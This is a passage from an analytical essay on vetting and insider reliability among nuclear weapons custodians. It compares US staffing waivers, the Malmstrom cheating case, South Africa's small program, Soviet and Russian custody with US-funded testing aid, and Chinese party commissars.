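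A commander who is short of people also has a good argument for ignoring a flag. When real danger is rare, most flags are false alarms, so he will probably be right each time he keeps a flagged person, and the absence of disasters will seem to confirm his judgment. But if he overrules every flag, the check protects no one. In the late 1960s, according to Abrams, high attrition led the US submarine service to accept 80 to 95 percent of its candidates. If a check flags 10 percent of candidates, a service that accepts 95 percent has to take at least half of the people flagged.

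In a small specialty, the certifying official and the reviewing official may both have trained or served with the person they are judging, and they may both need that person to keep the operation running. The reviewing official is supposed to provide some distance, but one who is also the person's friend and faces the same staffing problem provides very little.

Colleagues' reports are also hard to keep anonymous. If one of three people on a shift is reported for being drunk, he knows that one of the other two reported him. Surveys encouraged people in the missile force to speak openly after the cheating scandal, but they offer little anonymity when only ten people answer. Reporting a colleague can also leave the person who reports with extra work, since when a crew of ten loses one member, each of the others has 11 percent more to do.

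### Keeping people whom nobody can replace

Abrams describes a company commander at an Army nuclear missile site who spent three months ignoring a subordinate's request for a drug detection program. The commander knew he had little chance of getting PRP-certified replacements. He disregarded the Army's drug enforcement policies until some of his soldiers were arrested for drug possession. Because he did not look for drug use, he had nothing to formally waive, so there was no waiver on record for someone else to review.

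In 1982, the same congressional investigation uncovered the drug ring that an Army husband and wife ran in another Army missile battalion. Officials lacked hard evidence, so they left the ring's 23 PRP members certified. Abrams does not say that a shortage of people influenced that decision, so it is weaker evidence about scarcity than the company commander's case. However, the current PRP manual allows a certifying official to remove someone over a loss of confidence, without hard evidence. An official who can't replace 23 people has a strong reason not to use this power.

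In 1969, an Air Force major testified that he had kept three guards on nuclear security work because he was understaffed. He had kept them on after learning that they had dangerous psychiatric problems, and one of them allegedly lost control at the base while holding a loaded carbine. Christy and Rasmussen had warned in 1963 that commanders had used people they knew to be unstable for short-term duties and undoubtedly would again.

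These cases came to light through investigations and testimony, so they can't show how common the practice was. A survey of 167 military commanders suggests that many had reason to be tolerant. Nearly half thought drugs had somewhat lowered combat readiness, but only 10 percent saw a specific or identifiable effect. Several thought a marijuana user became a problem only when he was caught and the paperwork began.

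The submarine force was stricter. It had a zero-tolerance policy on drugs, and in 1980 it removed 589 enlisted men from its Atlantic boats, many for drug abuse. Congressional investigators noted that the cost and time of training replacements affected the fleet's readiness. A service can therefore enforce its standards during a shortage, but only if its leaders accept that some units will be less ready.

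### How the Air Force refilled Malmstrom

By the end of January 2014, the Air Force had temporarily decertified 92 of Malmstrom's roughly 190 launch officers. The remaining officers went from eight underground shifts a month to ten, according to Raatz's *Air Force, Global Strike Command taking aggressive action to address crew force*, an article from the command's own public affairs office. Staff officers, instructors and evaluators also took extra shifts, and people from elsewhere in the missile force filled in for the instructors and evaluators. General Wilson said that the command had contingency plans and that the mission had not suffered.

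The extra shifts alone could not have been enough, because if half of a crew force leaves and the other half works a quarter more, they cover only about 63 percent of the original schedule. By late March, U.S. Air Force officials had brought in crews from Minot and F.E. Warren, the other two missile bases, and were sending Malmstrom most of the new graduates from the training school at Vandenberg. They expected the base to be back at full strength within three months, which would be more than five months after the first suspensions. The nine officers whom the internal inquiry had cleared had to retrain and recertify before returning.

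The Air Force could replace the officers because launch officers followed standard procedures and it had about 500 of them across the three bases. The replacements were qualified, but they may not have been more honest than the people they replaced, since investigators had looked less closely at their bases. If dishonesty comes from a shared culture, replacements from that culture may also be dishonest.

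A state with only one crew would have had worse choices. It could keep the suspects on duty under close watch, have everyone else work much longer hours, bring in people before their vetting was complete, or stop operating the system. The PRP's interim certification allows people to start before full vetting in a limited way, but the rule against pairing two interim members would prevent a state from staffing a whole crew like this. The Soviet Navy was closer to the single-crew position than the US Navy. Abrams reports that it had trouble attracting enough sailors to missile submarines and kept one crew for each boat, while the US Navy kept two.

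In 2020, when COVID-19 threatened to keep workers at home, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warned that it would make civil nuclear plants shut down if they were not properly staffed, according to EUCI's *NRC to grant waivers for work hour limits at nuclear units*. But it relaxed its limits on working hours first. World Nuclear News' *NRC grants work hour exemptions to nuclear plants* reported that the commission had not considered a sudden and potentially long loss of staff when it wrote those limits.

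Plants could apply for a 60-day exemption if they set other limits, such as 86 hours of work in seven days, Utility Dive reported. The first seven plants to apply received approval within three days, according to Power Magazine. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2021) reported that a year later, the NRC was still waiving the usual 72-hour weekly limit at three plants because of staff shortages.

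The NRC could credibly threaten a shutdown because other power stations can usually replace one reactor's output. A government that relied on a single crew for its nuclear deterrent would find such a threat much harder to carry out. The crew and its commander would know this, so exemptions would probably undermine a rule requiring a shutdown.

### South Africa's small weapons program

South Africa secretly built nuclear weapons in the 1980s with very few people. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group that studies the spread of nuclear weapons, reports that the program at the state arms company Armscor employed about 100 people in the early 1980s. About 40 worked directly on the weapons, and only 20 built them. The staff had grown to 300 by 1989. Only native-born citizens with no other citizenship could get the necessary clearance, which made a small pool of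 specialists even smaller.

Horton (1999) estimates in *Out of (South) Africa* that about 1,000 people took part in South Africa's nuclear weapons program over the years, but never more than 300 at once, and that six to twelve people made the key decisions. By the end, therefore, at least 700 people had left with some knowledge of the work, and vetting the current staff could do little about them.

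The program also had to keep its specialists from leaving. When Armscor took over most of the weapons work, scientists at the civilian atomic energy agency became discouraged, and some left. An Armscor official said research on more advanced designs helped keep its own staff interested in the simpler bombs they were making. The research may have been a sensible way to retain people who were hard to replace, but it also gave them experience with more advanced weapons.

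South Africa combined vetting with controls on the weapons themselves. Each bomb came in two halves, and the staff never worked on both at the same time. Both halves could leave the vault together only after the head of government and three ministers had each entered part of a code. These controls limited the harm that any one of the 20 builders could do, however well the state had vetted them. Neither Horton nor the institute describes a theft or sabotage, but the government destroyed nearly all of the program's files, so the lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that the system worked.

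### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to train reserves. With ten posts, ten qualified people and a 4 percent removal rate, the chance of having an unfilled post by the end of the year is 34 percent. With 11 people it is 7 percent, and with 12 it is 1 percent. Two spares would cover most routine removals, but they would also increase the number of insiders by a fifth, and the chance that at least one of them is dangerous by about as much. They would not help much if half the crew had to be removed at once, as at Malmstrom. That would require a second crew, preferably trained and supervised separately, which would double the number of people with access. The PRP requires units to keep certified posts to a minimum, which limits access but also leaves them with fewer reserves.

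Reserves also have to stay in practice. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a US reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep a license active, and an operator who works fewer can return only under set conditions. An operator who moves into training or management can remain available by working about 60 hours a quarter. This need not displace the regular operators, because a post staffed around the clock has 182 twelve-hour shifts in a 91-day quarter and ten reserves would need only 50 of them. But each license covers a single facility, so a plant can't borrow operators from another one as easily as Malmstrom borrowed launch officers.

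Commanders must also keep vetting reserves, whom they see less often. The Department of Defense requires a special plan for evaluating certified members of the National Guard and Reserve, and a certifying official may need to contact a member's civilian employer. A state that trains reserves without paying for this evaluation would give access to people it knows less about.

Rotation, which Dumas recommended, lets a new commander assess each person afresh and makes it harder for a crew to become a closed circle of friends. But it also breaks up teams that work well, and Abrams cites a study that found team cohesion was probably the most important influence on nuclear crews' performance. Rotating people to posts outside the crew also increases the number of former insiders. If a crew of ten replaced everyone every three years, 40 people would have held its posts within 12 years.

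If people who lost their posts were compensated and not disgraced, commanders might be more willing to remove them and colleagues more willing to report them. The compensation would not have to cost much. A crew of ten with a 4 percent annual removal rate loses one person every two and a half years on average, so giving each person removed two years' salary would add about 8 percent to the payroll.

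South Africa's experience suggests what can happen without such an arrangement. In April 1993, its atomic energy agency laid off specialists as its budget shrank. A year later, the US Defense Intelligence Agency's cable *South Africa* (1994) relayed press reports that 16 missile and nuclear scientists were threatening to reveal secrets unless they received severance pay, and that they said they would build bombs for anyone who guaranteed their salaries. These scientists had lost their jobs because of budget cuts, but a specialist removed over doubts about reliability could have the same motive and few other employers. A state would need to promise the money in advance, because paying after a threat rewards the threat. If it paid too much, some people might pretend to be unfit so they could leave, much as some missile crews claimed stress to avoid shifts.

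Outside reviewers don't need the person they are judging to work the next shift. Abrams wanted psychiatrists from outside the unit to monitor everyone in the PRP, partly because commanders may be under the same stress as their crews. The Defense Department already uses an outside certifier in one unusual case. US Strategic Command certifies generals and admirals from commands with no PRP who take turns on the aircraft that can launch land-based missiles.

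But outsiders see less of a person's daily behavior, and they can't judge fitness for a job they know nothing about. Abrams complained that secrecy left some medical officers knowing little about the jobs they were screening people for. Telling these officers more would improve their judgment. It would also spread sensitive information, though they would not need access to the weapons themselves.

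A state can also reduce the number of people it can't do without. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Managing Fatigue* describes a case in which an important piece of equipment breaks down and only one worker has the skills to repair it. The plant can waive the limits on that worker's hours. If it had trained a second person or made the repair simpler, it might not need the waiver. Standard procedures made the missile force less dependent on particular officers, since an officer from Minot could take over a shift at Malmstrom.

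Making a job easier to hand over, however, requires written instructions, and Sandia's engineers were already worried about overly detailed manuals in 1961. A state can limit this risk by dividing the work so that a replacement learns one part but not enough to misuse the whole system.

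## Soviet and Russian custody: rival services and the decay after 1991

The Soviet Union divided nuclear work more than the United States did, among organizations that answered to different superiors and had reasons to distrust each other. By the end of the Soviet period, the armed services operated the missiles and aircraft, a secretive branch of the Defense Ministry ran the central stores of warheads, and the KGB, the state security service, watched the people in both. An officer would probably have needed help from someone outside his own chain of command to misuse a weapon.

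### Who held the warheads

The secret police were involved in the Soviet nuclear weapons program from the beginning, because Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's longtime security chief, supervised the atomic project until his arrest in June 1953. The military's role began with a small "special department" that the Defense Ministry created about 1947 to study American nuclear weapons, according to *12th Main Directorate*, a profile from the Federation of American Scientists. After the first Soviet test in 1949, the government merged this department with the agency that coordinated the atomic project. The merged body took charge of testing, storing and operating the weapons, and later became the 12th Main Directorate.

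For roughly the first decade, the Soviet Union stored every warhead apart from the missile or aircraft that would carry it. Accounts differ on who controlled the stores. Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, who spied for the United States and Britain in the early 1960s, reported that elite KGB troops guarded them but that the head of the Defense Ministry's artillery directorate was in charge. A US intelligence estimate of 1965 called the stores Defense Ministry depots. The journalist John Barron wrote in 1974 that the KGB had kept custody of the warheads until the late 1960s, when the military finally persuaded the leadership that nuclear weapons would be impractical in an internal struggle.

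If Barron was right, Soviet leaders kept the warheads with the KGB partly because they feared what the army might do with them in a domestic power struggle. The three accounts are compatible if Defense Ministry officers stored and maintained the warheads while KGB troops controlled access to them. That division of duties is a reconstruction, however, and Barron is the main source for the date of the handover.

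Separate storage became less practical as missiles improved and the Navy began longer voyages. The Soviet Union started keeping warheads on its long-range missiles and ships, within daily reach of the crews. Most other warheads stayed in storage and passed through several organizations before reaching a crew. They went from the assembly plant to a central store run by the 12th Main Directorate. Each armed service's 6th Directorate then took over the warheads meant for that service. Technical units stored them near the forces, transported them, and delivered them to the crews.

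| Organization | Part in custody in the late Soviet period | Answered to |
|---|---|---|
| 12th Main Directorate | Ran the central stores and supplied warheads to the services | Defense Ministry |
| 6th Directorates | Oversaw safety, security and accounting for each service's warheads | The armed service |
| Technical units | Stored, moved and handed over warheads near the forces | The armed service |
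| Missile, ship and aircraft crews | Operated the weapons | The armed service |
| KGB military counterintelligence | Watched military personnel, partly through informers | KGB |

KGB counterintelligence officers worked inside military units but did not report to the units' commanders. They recruited informers among the soldiers, who could not be sure which of their friends were reporting to the KGB. The informers could have weakened the kind of shared silence that protected the cheating officers at Malmstrom, because a member of the group might already have been reporting on it. But a commander could remain unaware of a custodian's drinking if the informer told only the KGB, and soldiers who suspected informers had good reason to keep their troubles to themselves.

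Outsiders still depend heavily on the directorate's own account of its history. *Non-strategic weapons storage and deployment procedures in Russia* (2022), published on analyst Pavel Podvig's website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, draws mainly on a United Nations institute's report, a history of Soviet warheads in Hungary, and a semi-official history of the directorate. Such a history may describe procedures accurately, but its writers have little reason to dwell on failures.

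### Choosing custodians by record and origin

In 1991, Abrams had no access to written Soviet rules for judging the reliability of nuclear personnel. He thought the Soviet Union probably had screening and monitoring similar to the PRP, but could describe only fragments of it. Officials read a recruit's dossier before assigning him to training, and used it to pick politically "sound" recruits for the rocket forces.

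Russians made up barely half of the Soviet population but held most of the sensitive nuclear posts. Abrams based this claim on a private communication from a Berkeley scholar and an expert quoted in a newspaper, so it is unclear whether the imbalance came from a formal rule, officers' preferences or who was available.

Ethnicity would be an extremely crude test for dangerous people. A rule admitting only Russians would exclude nearly half of the population, almost all of whom would never have sabotaged a weapon. Soviet leaders may have worried more that custodians in a rebellious republic would side with their neighbors against Moscow. Ethnicity is probably a somewhat better predictor of that, although still a weak one for any particular soldier.

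A good dossier and Russian origin did not guarantee sobriety. Abrams cites an estimate that officers and noncommissioned officers, who supervised everyone else, may have accounted for more than three-quarters of the alcoholics and heavy drinkers in the Soviet armed forces. An anti-alcohol campaign that began in 1985 hardly reduced consumption and encouraged a black market. The armed forces also trained soldiers twice a year on the dangers of drinking. They put known problem drinkers under observation and treatment, and could discharge them.

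### When the pay stopped

Soviet planners designed warhead security mainly to keep outsiders away. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Annual Report to Congress* (2002), a US intelligence assessment of Russian nuclear security, says that an attempt by an insider to steal a weapon had been "virtually unthinkable." The economic collapse of the 1990s made such an attempt easier to imagine, because the state stopped reliably paying the people it depended on.

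The 12th Main Directorate and the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based missiles, fell behind on wages and on food and housing allowances. In 1997, workers at one nuclear weapons storage site went on hunger strike, and the directorate closed the site. The next year, families from several nuclear units protested over unpaid wages and benefits. Russian newspapers reported that the Defense Ministry had paid most of what it owed by early 1999.

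Regular pay was still very low. An anonymous officer of the directorate said on Russian television in August 2001 that officers rarely earned more than $70 a month, and that their wives could not find work because the sites were so far from cities. At that salary, even a modest bribe of $10,000 would have been worth almost 12 years' pay. Several American accounts give the $70 figure, but they seem to go back to the same broadcast.

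Two violent incidents in September 1998 added to the worry. A young sailor killed several crewmates aboard a nuclear-powered Northern Fleet submarine, and soldiers at the Novaya Zemlya nuclear test site killed a fellow serviceman and took hostages. As far as is known, nobody tried to take a warhead in either case. The sailor belonged to the Navy, but FAS's *12th Main Directorate of the RF Ministry of Defense* (2003) lists the test site as part of the directorate.

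The following month, the directorate's chief, General Igor Valynkin, spoke of serious incidents at some of his facilities and promised stricter selection of people to work with warheads. He may have meant Novaya Zemlya, though the Director of Central Intelligence does not identify the incidents. In February 1999, Valynkin told reporters that "the greatest problem is the person who works with nuclear warheads", because that person knew the secrets and the security system and already had access.

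During the same crisis, his organization took control of the Navy's warhead stores in April 1998 and the Air Force's in May. General Eugene Habiger, then head of US Strategic Command, said the change was meant to standardize safety and security. It made one set of rules easier to apply, but left more warheads dependent on a single organization that was struggling to feed its people. By then it had fewer sites to guard, as US officials estimated that the number had fallen from more than 500 across the Soviet Union in 1990 to fewer than 100 by the middle of the decade. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Where the weapons are* (2017) put the number at 12 national stores and about 35 at bases.

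Oversight by a rival service was of little use against this kind of failure. An officer of the KGB, or later of its successor, the Federal Security Service (FSB), could report that the guards were hungry but could not pay them, and his own salary came from the same bankrupt state. Having one service check another works best when the two are unlikely to fail together, but unpaid wages put pressure on both at once.

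Still, the custodians seem to have coped better than many people feared. Valynkin said in August 2000 that nobody had ever attempted to steal or seize a nuclear weapon. Thieves did take weapons-usable uranium or plutonium from some Russian institutes, which came under different ministries and agencies. A deputy minister counted 21 reported attempts to steal such material from 1991 to 1994 and two from 1995 to 1999.

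The military's vetting may explain part of the contrast, but the form of the material may matter more. Warheads can be counted one by one, while a worker at a large plant could remove small amounts of powder without anyone noticing. At one site, American auditors also found that employees left the gate around a storage building open all day because the lock was too much trouble.

### What the United States supplied

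American officials worried that unpaid custodians might take bribes, so the United States paid for equipment to vet Russia's warhead custodians. It did so through the Cooperative Threat Reduction program, which helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. The most detailed account is *Russian-American Cooperation on Personnel Reliability* by Moon, who managed nuclear security work for the program.

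The directorate made the first request in 1997, for a laboratory to test for drugs and alcohol at its training center in Sergiyev Posad, north of Moscow. The Americans later added a second laboratory in the Russian Far East. By the end, they had supplied:

- 92,200 plastic cups with test strips for five types of drug;
- 33 polygraph systems;
- portable equipment for alcohol testing;
- training for 99 people in alcohol testing, 74 in operating polygraphs, 116 in assessing psychological stability and six in laboratory work.

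The program was smaller at any one time than these totals suggest. The Americans first sent 15 polygraphs made in the United States, then replaced them with 15 Russian ones, so the directorate may never have had many more than 15 in use. The drug-test cups, spread evenly over the 47 sites of 2017, come to about 1,960 per site, which would have lasted less than six weeks if 50 people at each site had taken a test every day. The directorate must have used them selectively or bought more.

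Moon gives no dollar cost for the personnel work, but part of it was delayed. The Sergiyev Posad laboratory lost a year of operation because contract interpreters confused "standards", the measured solutions used to calibrate its machines, with "samples" of drugs. The Russians were trying to import undiluted drugs, which export laws forbid.

The two sides shared surprisingly sensitive information, including sample polygraph questions and the blood alcohol levels they tested for. The United States gave the directorate a lightly redacted copy of the PRP directive, which the directorate used to write its own detailed rules. American officials were more careful about polygraph machines, and chose simpler models because they feared Russia might use advanced ones to hunt for American spies.

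American auditors could check that the polygraphs and alcohol testers were where they were supposed to be, and they saw the Sergiyev Posad laboratory during visits. GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2001) found that less than 5 percent of the program's aid, by value, was in places closed to American staff, but that figure covers the whole program, including much that was unrelated to personnel. In another report, GAO found that Russia's refusal to open many sites was slowing American help with security.

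It is also much easier for an auditor to check that polygraphs are in place than to learn what happens to people who fail. The machines could all be in the right rooms even if commanders ignored every result or used the tests to get rid of people they disliked. To tell whether either was happening, the auditor would have needed to see how many people failed, why, and how many of them kept their posts.

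Distrust eventually limited the exchange. In January 2001, a Russian delegation visited the US Navy base at Kings Bay, Georgia, to see how guards controlled access to nuclear weapons. Two of the visitors swapped identity cards to show that technology still depends on people, and the American contractor checking the cards let both through. When the Russians revealed the trick, guards drew their weapons and the tour ended. The Navy never invited the directorate back to a nuclear weapons base.

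The agreement lapsed in 2013. Moon reports that President Vladimir Putin gave the lack of return visits, which the Kings Bay incident had contributed to, as one reason for not extending it. He also writes that the people trained under the program kept the Russian vetting system going afterward. That is plausible, since the directorate had hired them, but the American inspections had ended by then.

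### Fit for this shift or fit for the career

The Russians used much of the same equipment as the Americans for a different purpose. American programs tested people at random to deter drinking and drug use across the whole workforce, and to remove those with a lasting problem. The directorate focused on whether people were fit for the next operation, checking for alcohol, drugs, stress or psychological trouble before guards started a shift or a crew moved warheads. When Russian officials asked whether the Americans had a test for hangovers, the Americans said they did not.

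Suppose, with invented numbers, that a guard works 150 shifts a year and arrives impaired for three of them. One random alcohol test on a working day has a 2 percent chance of catching him. A perfect test before every shift would catch him all three times. Random testing works better against someone who takes drugs only on leave, because he can stop early enough to pass a test he knows is coming but can't prepare as easily for an unannounced one.

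Moon describes how the directorate handled stress during a field exercise. A computer measured how quickly people answered simple questions, and those who were too slow went to a "relaxation" tent, where they could sleep or listen to calming music. They returned to duty after passing a second test. The test was much more modest than the magical test of mental stability that the Americans had at first suspected the Russians of wanting. It was not meant to predict betrayal, only to measure whether a person was slower than usual that day, which a supervisor can check again an hour later.

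Under the Russian approach, someone who failed a check missed the operation but did not necessarily face any further penalty. This gave people less reason to hide that they were unfit for duty than the American rules did, under which a failed test could mean removal or criminal charges. It also suited an organization short of staff, because a commander had to replace the person only for one shift. But a heavy drinker who sobered up before each shift could keep his access for years. Neither country adopted the other's method alongside its own, though a state could have used both.

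Mild penalties were especially important because a custodian had so much to lose. The directorate usually kept people at one base for most of their careers, their housing came with the job, and they often stayed in the same community after retiring. Moon thought that families in these remote settlements knew each other well enough to spot strange behavior quickly. They probably did, but the sailors at Bangor also noticed strange behavior, and nobody reported it. A man who reports his neighbor in a closed settlement may cause the neighbor's family to lose their home, and then has to keep living beside people who know he reported it.

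The directorate made collusion harder in several ways, including having a supervisor watch the two people who carried out any operation on a warhead. If two in every 100 people would misuse a weapon, as in the earlier illustration, and the three were independent, all three would be willing in eight cases out of a million, a fiftieth of the figure for a pair. But people who have lived next door to each other for 15 years are not independent, so the real gain was smaller.

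Where trains delivered warheads, the directorate put bulletproof glass inside the operations center to separate the railway guards from the site's own guards. Both groups had the same clearances, but they stayed separated even while exchanging custody-transfer documents. This applied the old Soviet idea of rival custodians within one organization. It also partly compensated for how close-knit the settlements were, because a group of friends at one site would still have had to deal with strangers from the train.

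Admission depended heavily on Valynkin, who reportedly recruited top students, put them through drug, alcohol and polygraph tests, and then interviewed every new candidate himself. A demanding chief can keep standards high and resist pressure from an understaffed base. But if he has a blind spot, it affects the screening of everyone he admits.

The old political dossier also did not cover religious extremism. Before September 2001, Russian officials, worried about Chechen terrorism, asked their American counterparts how to detect such extremism among custodians. The Americans had no method to offer, and the two sides did not pursue the subject.

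### Vetting since 2022

Less information has come out since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The fullest account is the BBC's *Russian deserter reveals war secrets of guarding nuclear base*, a 2024 interview with a former officer whom it calls Anton. He served in a rapid-reaction unit that guarded nuclear weapons. Documents he showed the BBC confirmed his rank, unit and base, but the BBC could not verify all the events he described.

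Anton said selection was strict, the base had no conscripts, and everyone faced constant checks and lie-detector tests. Pay was much higher than elsewhere in the forces, and the troops were not sent to war. Part of his job was keeping his soldiers from bringing telephones onto the base. Anyone who wanted a visit from their parents had to apply to the FSB three months in advance.

On these points the system looks stronger than it did in the 1990s. The state now pays its custodians well, which addresses the problem Valynkin's staff had then. The polygraph also seems to be used more widely. Moon understood that the directorate wanted it for recruiting and screening candidates, but Anton described repeated tests of people already in their posts. Either the Russians expanded its use or they had always used it more than they told the Americans.

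Constant polygraph testing can frighten people, even though it does not make the test more accurate. Anton stopped speaking to his friends at the base because they might have to discuss him during a polygraph test, and contact with him could lead to criminal charges.

His own removal came after he refused an order, and had nothing to do with drink, debt or illness. Shortly after the invasion, he said, his superiors told him to lecture his soldiers from written guidelines which said that Ukrainian civilians were combatants and should be destroyed. He considered the order criminal and refused, and they transferred him to an ordinary assault brigade bound for the front.

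If his account is accurate, the authorities removed the officer to punish him for refusing to spread an incitement to war crimes. Anyone else at the base with similar doubts would have learned that they could be punished for refusing too.

The transfer also undermined the security system. It gave Anton a strong motive to leave Russia, and he still knew what he had learned at the nuclear base. He believed that the FSB would have reacted decisively if he had run from the base and that he probably could not have left the country. Once he was in the assault brigade, the special controls on people with high clearances no longer stopped him, and he escaped abroad with help from a volunteer group. He later told a foreign broadcaster how quickly his unit at the base could respond to an attack.

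Russia's civilian nuclear industry also continues to check employees before work. The newsletter *Russian Nuclear Security Update #25* (vaee) describes a branch where medical staff evaluate 53 employees every weekday and 12 on each weekend day or holiday. The staff can bar anyone with a problem from working and must tell the branch's managers. The practice resembles what the Americans saw at the directorate, although these employees do not guard warheads.

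### Safer, or only harder to read?

Supporters of the Soviet design can point out that no theft of a Russian warhead is known, despite years in which many custodians were poor, angry and short of food. A plot would have had to get past people in separate organizations, and a conspirator could never be sure that none of his partners was an informer. This is a reasonable argument that the design protected against small conspiracies, which it was best suited to prevent.

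The clean record is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if someone had attempted a theft once every ten years on average, there would have been a 37 percent chance of a decade with no attempts. The record also depends on officials admitting any attempt, and Valynkin had a strong reason not to, because he was responsible for the weapons and was publicly reassuring people about them.

Russian officials have sometimes contradicted each other even about events they chose to discuss. Valynkin said that the authorities had twice stopped terrorists from scouting nuclear weapons storage sites in the early 2000s. In September 2007 his successor, Vladimir Verkhovtsev, said that an investigation had found only people picking mushrooms. ODNI's *Annual Report to Congress* (2011), from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, includes both statements but does not resolve the contradiction.

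Secrecy hid problems from Russians as well. *Soviet nuclear support troops (“mute” troops) and exercise "Uranium-6"*, an account of the units that supplied warheads to the Soviet army, describes some of those units as competent and others as careless. It treats the secrecy as fortunate, because armies on the offensive needed confidence in their nuclear support. But soldiers who did not know about the carelessness could not complain about it, and neither could anyone else outside the small circle responsible for it.

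The anonymous officer who spoke on television in 2001 said that alarms worked only half the time and that the sites were understaffed. His claims are as hard to check as Valynkin's. Ten years later, ODNI thought an unauthorized launch highly unlikely but still considered the stockpile potentially vulnerable to an insider. ODNI also reported suicides, hazing and accidental shootings among Interior Ministry guards at nuclear facilities, although these guards worked for neither the directorate nor the FSB.

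Rival services also need someone above them to settle their disputes and keep either from taking over. ODNI wrote that it would be more concerned about someone bypassing the launch controls if central political authority broke down. Soviet authority had nearly broken down in August 1991, when the head of the KGB helped lead a coup attempt.

The rivalry probably made theft by a few conspirators harder. But guards still went hungry and their officers still drank, and there is no good evidence that the rivalry made individual custodians more reliable. The Pentagon's yearly counts of decertifications leave much unexplained, but Abrams could at least use them to see that removals fell after drug testing began. He found no such figures for the Soviet Union, and Moon gives none for Russia, so outsiders can't tell whether the 12th Main Directorate removed more people when the pay stopped or kept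 everyone it had.

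## Party control of China's nuclear forces

The Soviet Union used separate services to watch the people who held its warheads, but China does much of this monitoring within the unit, where a political officer shares authority with the commander and answers to the Communist Party through a separate chain of command. Political loyalty is a formal duty for Chinese officers because the People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the party. The PLA's supreme command, the Central Military Commission, draws its power from the party's Central Committee, not from state law.

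### Two leaders in one unit

The fullest recent description of this system is *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), a paper from T2COM, a US Army command. It covers China's ground forces, but the Rocket Force, which operates the land-based missiles, also has a political commissar, a political work department and a party committee. Units that store warheads have had commissars too. Stokes (2013) names one who served at the central warhead base until 1979. His study, *Securing Nuclear Arsenals*, is a chapter of *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises*, edited by Henry Sokolski and Bruno Tertrais.

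In a brigade, the commander runs training and operations. The commissar runs political education, discipline and morale, and manages the personnel files. The brigade's party committee votes on major decisions. The commissar is its secretary and the commander is its deputy secretary, and both are supposed to accept the result. In an emergency either of them can act alone, but the committee reviews the decision afterward. A company has a political instructor and a party branch. A platoon has only a small party group.

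The committee also controls careers. A commander can recommend an officer for promotion, but the commissar and the committee must approve. They consider professional ability as well as politics. When the PLA set up five regional theater commands, the Rocket Force's committee recommended almost 100 officers for them, and CCAS's *China-PLA* reports that the committee looked for people who were experienced, capable and quick to adjust.

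In the American program, the certifying official and the reviewing official normally belong to the same chain of command, and both need the unit to perform well. A Chinese commissar reports to the commissar at the next level up, and his reports cover the commander's loyalty. At Malmstrom, a commissar could have reported the cheating without going through the squadron commander. But he would also have been responsible for the squadron's discipline, so he might have preferred to keep quiet.

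Two other bodies report to the Central Military Commission. Its discipline inspection body investigates corruption. South China Morning Post's *Chinese President Xi Jinping appoints new military anti-corruption chief* (2026) reports that Zhang Shuguang took over that body in July 2026. The Politics and Law Commission oversees military courts, prosecutors and security work. The missile force's headquarters also had a bureau for nuclear security and control, according to Stokes.

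All this gives the party several chances to notice disobedience, graft or discontent. Commissars handle grievances and arrange mental health support, so they might well hear about a soldier who talked of suicide, as the Marine Patrick Jelly did at Bangor. But a soldier in trouble may not want to confide in the officer who keeps his file and reports on his loyalty.

Loyalty is also easy to fake, because anyone can learn the approved answers in a political class, and an officer who takes bribes has more reason than most to learn them well. In June 2024, President Xi Jinping called for more effort against corruption in a speech at a conference on political work in the military. *Corruption, Cashiering, Continued Progress* (Erickson, 2025) reproduces a photograph of the audience, whose front row includes the commander of the Rocket Force and the navy's political commissar, both of whom the party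 has since removed.

Shared command, like the two-person rule, works as a check only if the two people are independent. If a corrupt patron fills both posts with officers who paid him, neither is likely to report the other.

T2COM adds that the need for consensus can slow decisions and that the emphasis on ideology can crowd out military skill. It was looking for weaknesses that American forces could exploit, and it relied heavily on Chinese manuals and regulations from 1995 to 2004, which are better evidence of how the system is supposed to work than of how it works in practice.

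### Warheads in the Cultural Revolution

The system faced its hardest test soon after China built its first weapons. In May 1966 Mao Zedong called for the removal of "revisionists" and appealed to young radicals, the Red Guards, to help. At the time, the nuclear program was concentrated in Qinghai province, in the northwest. Weapons came from the 221 Factory, near the town of Haiyan. A military organization called 22 Base had one regiment guarding the factory and another storing warheads.

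Stokes bases his account of what followed on what he calls limited historical data. In September 1966 the factory's engineers split into rival factions. In January 1967 a radical group from a military institute in Harbin, led by Mao's nephew Mao Yuanxin, tried to occupy nuclear facilities. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the weapons program, had the group intercepted. A month later Wang Enmao, the military commander in Xinjiang, threatened to seize the nuclear test base at Lop Nur unless Mao restrained the Red Guards.

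The worst violence came on February 23. Radicals, including a faction from the 221 Factory, had occupied the offices of Qinghai's main newspaper in the provincial capital. Troops retook the building, killing 169 civilians and injuring 178. Stokes does not place any nuclear weapons there, but the fight mattered for custody because people from the weapons factory had joined one side of an armed conflict.

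On March 5, at Nie's urging, Premier Zhou Enlai authorized martial law in Qinghai and sent the army to take control of the factory. Jia Qianrui, the general who had led the survey for warhead storage sites in 1958, headed the five-member committee in charge. By June 17 the province was calm enough for China to test its first hydrogen bomb.

The leadership had already been trying to keep politics out of the program. *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles* (Kulacki, 2015) draws on Chinese histories that describe two appeals to Zhou. Managers in Qinghai appealed because they feared that Red Guards, who were commandeering trains across the country, would take the train due to carry warheads to a test. Nie asked Zhou for an order banning wall posters, public denunciations and mass protests inside the nuclear complex.

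On October 27, 1966, China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead over populated parts of its own territory. According to Kulacki, Zhou had chaired the meeting that approved the test on March 11, before the Cultural Revolution began, and Mao also authorized it. The officials in charge were afraid that radicals would delay the test, not speed it up. Kulacki was correcting an account by Stokes, who wrote that radical calls to speed up the program had inspired the missile force to conduct the test, and that some people thought it was unauthorized. A journalist had then written that Red Guards launched the missile, which Kulacki also disputed.

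Kulacki's argument is the stronger one. The only source he found for the claim was an extract from Nie's memoirs, which he reads as describing a careful decision by the leadership. But his own evidence comes from state-approved histories. Their writers had reason to make the leaders look in control, and the archives they drew on are closed.

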